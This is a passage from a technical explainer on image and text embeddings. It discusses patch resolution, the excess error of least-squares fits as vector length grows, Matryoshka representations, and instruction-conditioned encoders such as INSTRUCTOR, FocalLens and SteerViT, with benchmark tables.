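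Results for SigLIP 2 in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) follow a similar pattern. When one encoder went from 256 patches to 729, its score for questions about documents rose from 15.7 to 24.6. Its score on MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge, barely changed, going from 35.7 to 35.5. The highest-ranked combination used a medium-sized encoder with 1,024 patches and ranked above one that used a larger encoder with 576 patches.

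More patches help less if their vectors contain little local information. *DINOv3* tests this by tracking objects through video at three resolutions. As resolution increased, the DINOv3 model's score rose from 71.1 to 79.7 and then 83.3, while SigLIP 2's rose from 56.1 to 62.3 and then only to 62.9. Using more patches also takes more computation, about four times as much for the largest DINOv3 encoder when the image's width and height double.

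None of these comparisons isolates the effect of embedding dimension, because encoders with more parameters usually produce longer embeddings too. In Xue and colleagues' linear model, a longer embedding could recover a suppressed feature in some cases but not others.

### The labels that a longer vector needs

Even if a longer vector contains every factor, a later task still has to find the ones it needs. Suppose a target is a weighted sum of $d$ Gaussian features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and someone fits the weights by least squares on $n$ labelled examples. The errors in the fitted weights come only from the noise, and their expected contribution to the error on new examples is

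$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma (X^\top X)^{-1}\big) = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1},$$

where $X$ contains the features of the labelled examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The formula requires $n > d + 1$. With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, this excess error is about 0.11 for 100 features and about 9.1 for 900. The second is 82 times the first, although the longer vector may contain everything in the shorter one.

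Leaving features out can also increase error. Suppose the 800 extra features include an independent factor that contributes variance $b$ to the target. With 1,000 labels, the excess error without that factor is $b + 0.11(1+b)$, because the missing factor also acts as noise. The longer vector is then better only if $b$ is above about 8.1. With 10,000 labels, it is better once $b$ exceeds about 0.09. Keeping the same detail can therefore lower error on a task with many labels and raise it on a task with few.

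Regularisation can greatly reduce this excess error if the target depends on the features with the most variance. Suppose it depends on 100 features with variance 1, and the other 800 have variance 0.01. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights to the average squared error. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the excess error is about 0.09, plus about 1% of the variance that the useful features explain. But the penalty also mostly removes the low-variance features from the fit, as with the unequal codes that Balestriero and LeCun compared. If the target depended on one of those features instead, the fit would shrink its contribution to about 8% of the correct size.

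Disentangled features also help when a target depends on only a few coordinates. If it depends on five and someone knows which five, the formula gives an excess error of 5/994, or about 0.005, however long the full vector is. If the five aren't known, methods that favour solutions with few nonzero weights can search for them. The error added by the search grows only with the logarithm of the vector's length, provided that the coordinates aren't too strongly correlated.

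### Vectors that can be cut short

Matryoshka representations, which Aditya Kusupati and colleagues proposed in 2022, let the user choose the length later. The name refers to Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Training applies the same kind of loss to several beginnings of the vector at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} c_m\, \mathcal{L}_m(z_{1:m})$$

Here $z_{1:m}$ contains the first $m$ coordinates, $M$ is a list of lengths such as 8, 16 and 32, and $c_m$ is the weight on length $m$. Training pushes the first 8 coordinates to work as well as possible alone, the next 8 to add what is most useful after that, and so on. Someone with few labels can then keep only the beginning of the vector.

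The training loss, the data and the weights $c_m$ determine the order. In the earlier example, the nuisance has variance 9 and the class has variance 1. A nested code of two coordinates trained to reconstruct both has no error in either order, but the first coordinate alone has a lower error if it stores the nuisance, so the nuisance comes first. If the loss is a classifier's error instead, the class comes first.

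Cutting a vector from 900 coordinates to 100 lowers the excess error from 9.1 to 0.11 only if the first 100 contain what the task needs. A single ordering of the coordinates also may not suit every vector length. In Stiles and Wornell's example, the most important task changed with the number of bits available.

### Size and the choice of training images

Larger encoders leave out fewer factors, but they still leave some out. The small DINOv3 encoder in the earlier table has about a fiftieth of SigLIP 2's parameters but segments images better, scoring 47.0 compared with 42.7. Size did contribute, because the small encoder learned from the one with 6.7 billion parameters. But the comparison shows that a vector's contents depend heavily on the training signal, even when there is plenty of capacity.

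The choice of training images also reflects assumptions about later tasks. Meta's researchers started with about 17 billion images from Instagram. They selected a balanced sample, added images that resembled those in existing data sets relevant to later tasks, and included some standard data sets directly. *DINOv3* reports that, in shorter training runs, using this mixture instead of the raw pool raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%. Accuracy on a collection of plant and animal species rose from 70.1% to 87.0%, and a score for recognising landmarks in Paris rose from 63.3 to 85.9.

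For some tasks, training on the right images helps more than having twenty times as many parameters. The researchers also trained DINOv3 on satellite images and used it to estimate forest height in France. A satellite encoder with 0.3 billion parameters had an average error of 2.07 metres, compared with 2.17 for a 6.7-billion-parameter encoder trained on web images. A 6.7-billion-parameter satellite encoder reduced the error only to 2.02. On a set of satellite image classification tasks, however, the large web encoder averaged 81.6%, slightly ahead of the large satellite encoder's 81.1%.

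## Image and text embeddings that change with a stated task

Even the largest of these image encoders computes a photograph's representation before anyone states a task. Goodfellow and colleagues expected later systems to represent different factors for different tasks, and some encoders now take a written instruction along with the input. Such an encoder can give the same photograph one embedding for "the breed of the dog" and another for "the place".

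### Instructions for text

The approach developed in text search. The question "Who sings the song 'Love Story'?" should be close to a rewording of itself if the task is to find duplicate questions, but close to an article about the song if the task is to find the answer. *One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi et al., 2022) introduced INSTRUCTOR, which puts an instruction before the text, runs both through a transformer, and averages the final vectors of the text's words but not the instruction's. The instruction therefore affects the embedding only by changing how the transformer processes the text.

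Most of the 330 training data sets had instructions but no pairs of matching texts, so the researchers built the pairs. For classification data, they used an older embedder to find similar texts, then labeled two similar texts a positive pair if they had the same class label and a negative pair if they didn't. For example, a favorable and an unfavorable review of the same film form a negative pair when the instruction is to classify emotion, but they could form a positive pair for a task about topics.

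The loss is contrastive, like SimCLR's, but the network embeds each text together with its own instruction. A question and the document that answers it can therefore have different instructions.

On 70 evaluation data sets, 66 of them new to the model, INSTRUCTOR averaged 58.4, compared with 55.1 for the model it started from. The previous best model scored 56.5 with 14 times as many parameters. To test the effect of the instructions more directly, Su and colleagues divided the training data into tasks that match texts of the same kind, such as duplicate questions, and tasks that match different kinds, such as questions and documents. Training on both groups together hurt performance without instructions but improved it with them, so one network could learn two ideas of similarity that otherwise conflict.

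### Four photographs of dogs

Suppose an image encoder describes each photograph with two numbers, ±2 for the breed of the dog and ±1 for the place. An instruction to attend to the place halves the first number and doubles the second. The last two columns give each photograph's cosine similarity to the corgi on the beach:

| Photograph | Fixed embedding | With "the place" | Similarity, fixed | Similarity, "the place" |
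|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi on a beach | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Corgi in a kitchen | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Poodle on a beach | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poodle in a kitchen | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |

The nearest neighbour changes from the other corgi to the other beach.

If the encoder had discarded the place before the instruction arrived, both corgis would have the embedding (2, 0), and no later operation could separate them. An instruction can bring out only information that the network still carries when the instruction enters. More information is available when it enters early, but even an instruction at the first layer can't recover a crumb that disappeared when the photograph was shrunk to fit the encoder.

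### Images alike in a named respect

*GeneCIS* (Vaze, Carion and Misra, 2023) is a benchmark for this kind of similarity. Each problem has a reference image, a written condition and a gallery of 10 or 15 images with one right answer. If the reference image shows a white laptop and the condition is "color", the answer is another white laptop. The gallery also contains laptops of other colours and white objects of other kinds, so neither the image nor the condition should be enough alone to find the answer.

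Two of the four tasks ask for an image that shares a named attribute or object with the reference. The other two ask for the same thing with a changed attribute, or the same scene with an added object. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the first choice was right:

| Method | Same attribute | Changed attribute | Same object | Added object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
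| CLIP, image only | 17.7 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CLIP, condition only | 10.2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| CLIP, average of both | 15.6 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Trained combiner | 19.0 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

The combiner is a small network that merges the embeddings of the reference and the condition. Vaze and colleagues trained it on 1.6 million examples extracted automatically from captions. If one image's caption mentions a horse on a meadow and another's mentions a horse on canvas, the first image is the reference, the second is the target, and "on canvas" is the condition. A contrastive loss pulls the merged embedding towards the target's embedding.

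Even the combiner averaged only 16.8%. Some errors may come from the benchmark, since the researchers found inconsistencies in the annotations they built it from. Better general-purpose encoders helped little. A 10-point gain in CLIP's ImageNet accuracy added only about 1 point on GeneCIS. For some conditions, such as colour, an ordinary embedding already works well. CLIP without the condition was right 41.9% of the time when given three guesses on the shared-attribute task, compared with 41.5% for the combiner.

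### An instruction among the image patches

The combiner applies the condition after the encoder has finished. *FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) instead converts the instruction into one vector and feeds it to CLIP's image encoder alongside the patches, so every layer can use it.

They trained on triplets of an image, an instruction and an answer. One photograph shows a Yorkshire terrier in a green cloth. If the instruction asks what the dog is wearing, the answer describes the cloth, and if it asks for the type of dog, the answer names the breed. For a batch of $N$ triplets with images $x_i$, instructions $c_i$ and answers $y_i$, the loss is

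$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\phi(x_i, c_i)\cdot T(y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\phi(x_i, c_i)\cdot T(y_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $\phi$ is the conditioned image encoder, $T$ is a frozen text encoder and $\tau$ is a temperature. Batches include the same image with different instructions. An encoder that ignored the instruction would give both copies of the terrier the same vector, and the probabilities of the two answers can't add up to more than 1. Its average loss on the two copies would be at least ln 2, or 0.69, however well it recognised dogs and cloth.

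Hsieh and colleagues also built a version from LLaVA, a multimodal language model. They compared both with plain CLIP and two earlier models that accept instructions, InstructBLIP and *MagicLens* (2024). The first three columns use mean average precision, which is high when matching images come first in the ranking, and the facial scores are rescaled so that guessing gives 0. The GeneCIS columns give the percentage of correct answers within three guesses:

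| Model | Colour of simple shapes | Outline of simple shapes | 29 facial attributes | GeneCIS, same attribute | GeneCIS, same object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 90.2 | 13.6 | 43.1 | 25.8 |
| InstructBLIP | not tested | not tested | 16.2 | 47.0 | 34.0 |
| MagicLens | not tested | not tested | 13.4 | 39.0 | 35.5 |
| FocalLens from CLIP | 87.3 | 93.5 | 21.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| FocalLens from LLaVA | 99.9 | 82.6 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 30.2 |

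The CLIP version improved greatly on colour, which plain CLIP ranked poorly, and on shared objects, but hardly at all on shared attributes in GeneCIS.

The LLaVA version did best on colour but scored only 14.5 at finding other photographs of the same person, compared with 46.8 for the CLIP version. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it relies on what words can express, and few people could describe a face well enough to identify the person.

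### Early and late entry

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, compared early and late instructions on the same frozen encoders. Their method, SteerViT, inserts a new layer into every other block of the encoder. In each one, the patch vectors $Z$ gather information $\hat Z$ from the words of the instruction, and the network adds it through a gate:

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \tanh(\alpha)\,\hat{Z}$$

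Training starts with $\alpha = 0$, so the encoder's behavior is initially unchanged. The network then learns to mark the patches that a described object covers, using the loss $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$, where $y_i$ is the fraction of patch $i$ inside the object and $p_i$ is the prediction. In the late version, the text enters only after the encoder's final layer.

For the main test, the researchers used an image editor to add one of five objects, such as a fruit bowl, to photographs of six kinds of scene. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the encoder had to find another kitchen with one. Guessing is right about 20% of the time:

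| Frozen encoder | No instruction | Late instruction | Early instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.7% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| SigLIP | 38.3% | 75.4% | 91.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 21.8% | 41.0% | 74.9% |

Without an instruction, DINOv2 mostly matched the scene, but adding the instruction late recovered nearly everything that adding it early did. Its final patch vectors must therefore still have contained information about most of the objects. The masked autoencoder had a larger gap between early and late, but this doesn't prove that its vectors had lost that information. Adding the instruction early also gives the network more layers in which to use it, and an encoder trained to help reconstruct pixels probably keeps some information about an object like a fruit bowl.

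Early entry mattered more for telling a particular mug or shoe from others of its kind. DINOv2 scored 29.6 without instructions. With detailed descriptions of the objects, it scored 58.1 with early entry and 36.6 with late entry. With only a word such as "mug", it scored 27.9 with early entry and 26.5 with late entry.

An encoder could pass the fruit-bowl test by detecting fruit bowls without comparing the photographs, because the instruction names the object for the query and for every image in the collection. When Ruthardt and colleagues named the wrong object, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 47.7%, which confirms that the result depends on the instruction but doesn't rule out this shortcut. The shared-object task in GeneCIS uses unedited photographs and is harder because the scene must match too. SteerViT raised DINOv2's first-choice accuracy on that task from 9.6% to 25.4%.

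### The cost of a stored collection

An image search engine normally computes its embeddings once and stores them. If the instruction changes the embedding of every image, each new instruction requires another pass through the collection. At 500 images a second, a million photographs take about 33 minutes. Twenty instructions take 11 hours and require 20 times the storage. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) describes this problem for images of skin lesions, where each attribute needs its own database. It uses a hierarchical search, intended to save space, that also relies on ordinary embeddings.

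Introducing the task after encoding can avoid the extra passes through the encoder. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that converts the name of an attribute into a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$. To search by that attribute, the method replaces the query's CLIP embedding $v$ with $Wv + b$ and leaves the stored embeddings unchanged.

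Changing only the query requires a stronger adjustment than changing all the embeddings. In the dog example, the adjustment multiplies the breed coordinate by $w_1$ and the place coordinate by $w_2$. If all four embeddings change, the poodle on the beach becomes the nearest neighbour when $w_2 > 2w_1$. If only the query changes, $w_2$ must exceed $4w_1$, because the stored embeddings still give the breed twice the weight. The training loss accounts for this by comparing changed queries with unchanged embeddings.

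On three test collections, this raised mean average precision from 33.8 to 77.0, from 43.7 to 86.3 and from 25.2 to 41.0. The best scores from adapters trained separately for each attribute were 49.5, 49.3 and 23.7. However, Fioresi and colleagues had labelled training images for the attributes they tested, so these scores don't measure how well the method handles a new attribute.

Even when a user chooses the factor at the time of use, the result still depends on choices made during training. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) trained a multimodal model on about a million human judgements of which of three images differed most in a stated aspect, such as lighting. The model agreed with a randomly chosen person 64.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the best existing model and 67.5% for a second person. (A model could exceed 67.5% by always picking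 the most popular answer.) But another model had proposed the aspects, so the data may lack any that that model couldn't recognise. Naming a factor also doesn't fully isolate it. Given a picture of two ducks and asked to compare the number of objects, the trained model rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things.

### One fixed representation with a head for each task

The alternative is to run a fixed encoder once and train a small head, such as a linear classifier, for each task. The stored embeddings then serve every task, and labelled examples specify the factor without anyone having to name it. Someone who can't explain how they tell forged stamps from genuine ones couldn't write a useful instruction, but they could still label stamps to train a head.

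Some of Ruthardt and colleagues' results favour this approach. Linear classifiers trained on plain DINOv2 embeddings averaged 89.0% on three data sets of birds, cars and dog breeds. With early instructions naming the general category, such as "dog", they averaged 87.7%, but late instructions raised the average to 91.8%.

A head needs labels for every new task, and it can't recover information the encoder has lost. An instruction added after encoding can't recover it either. Instructions may help most when labels are scarce. When trained on five labelled photographs of each of 118 dog breeds, a linear classifier was 5.3 percentage points more accurate with FocalLens embeddings than with CLIP's. FocalLens also had extra training, so the instruction may not account for the whole gain.

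Ruthardt and colleagues also compared SteerViT with copies of DINOv2 fine-tuned separately for each of 100 personal objects, which takes more computation than training a small head. A single SteerViT model scored 58.1 at recognising the objects, compared with 48.0 for the specialised copies, though the copies were slightly better at retrieving images of the objects (79.6 against 77.3). To reach these scores, SteerViT needed a detailed description of each object, which a multimodal language model supplied. When the instruction was just "mug" or "shoe", SteerViT did slightly worse than plain DINOv2 with no instruction.
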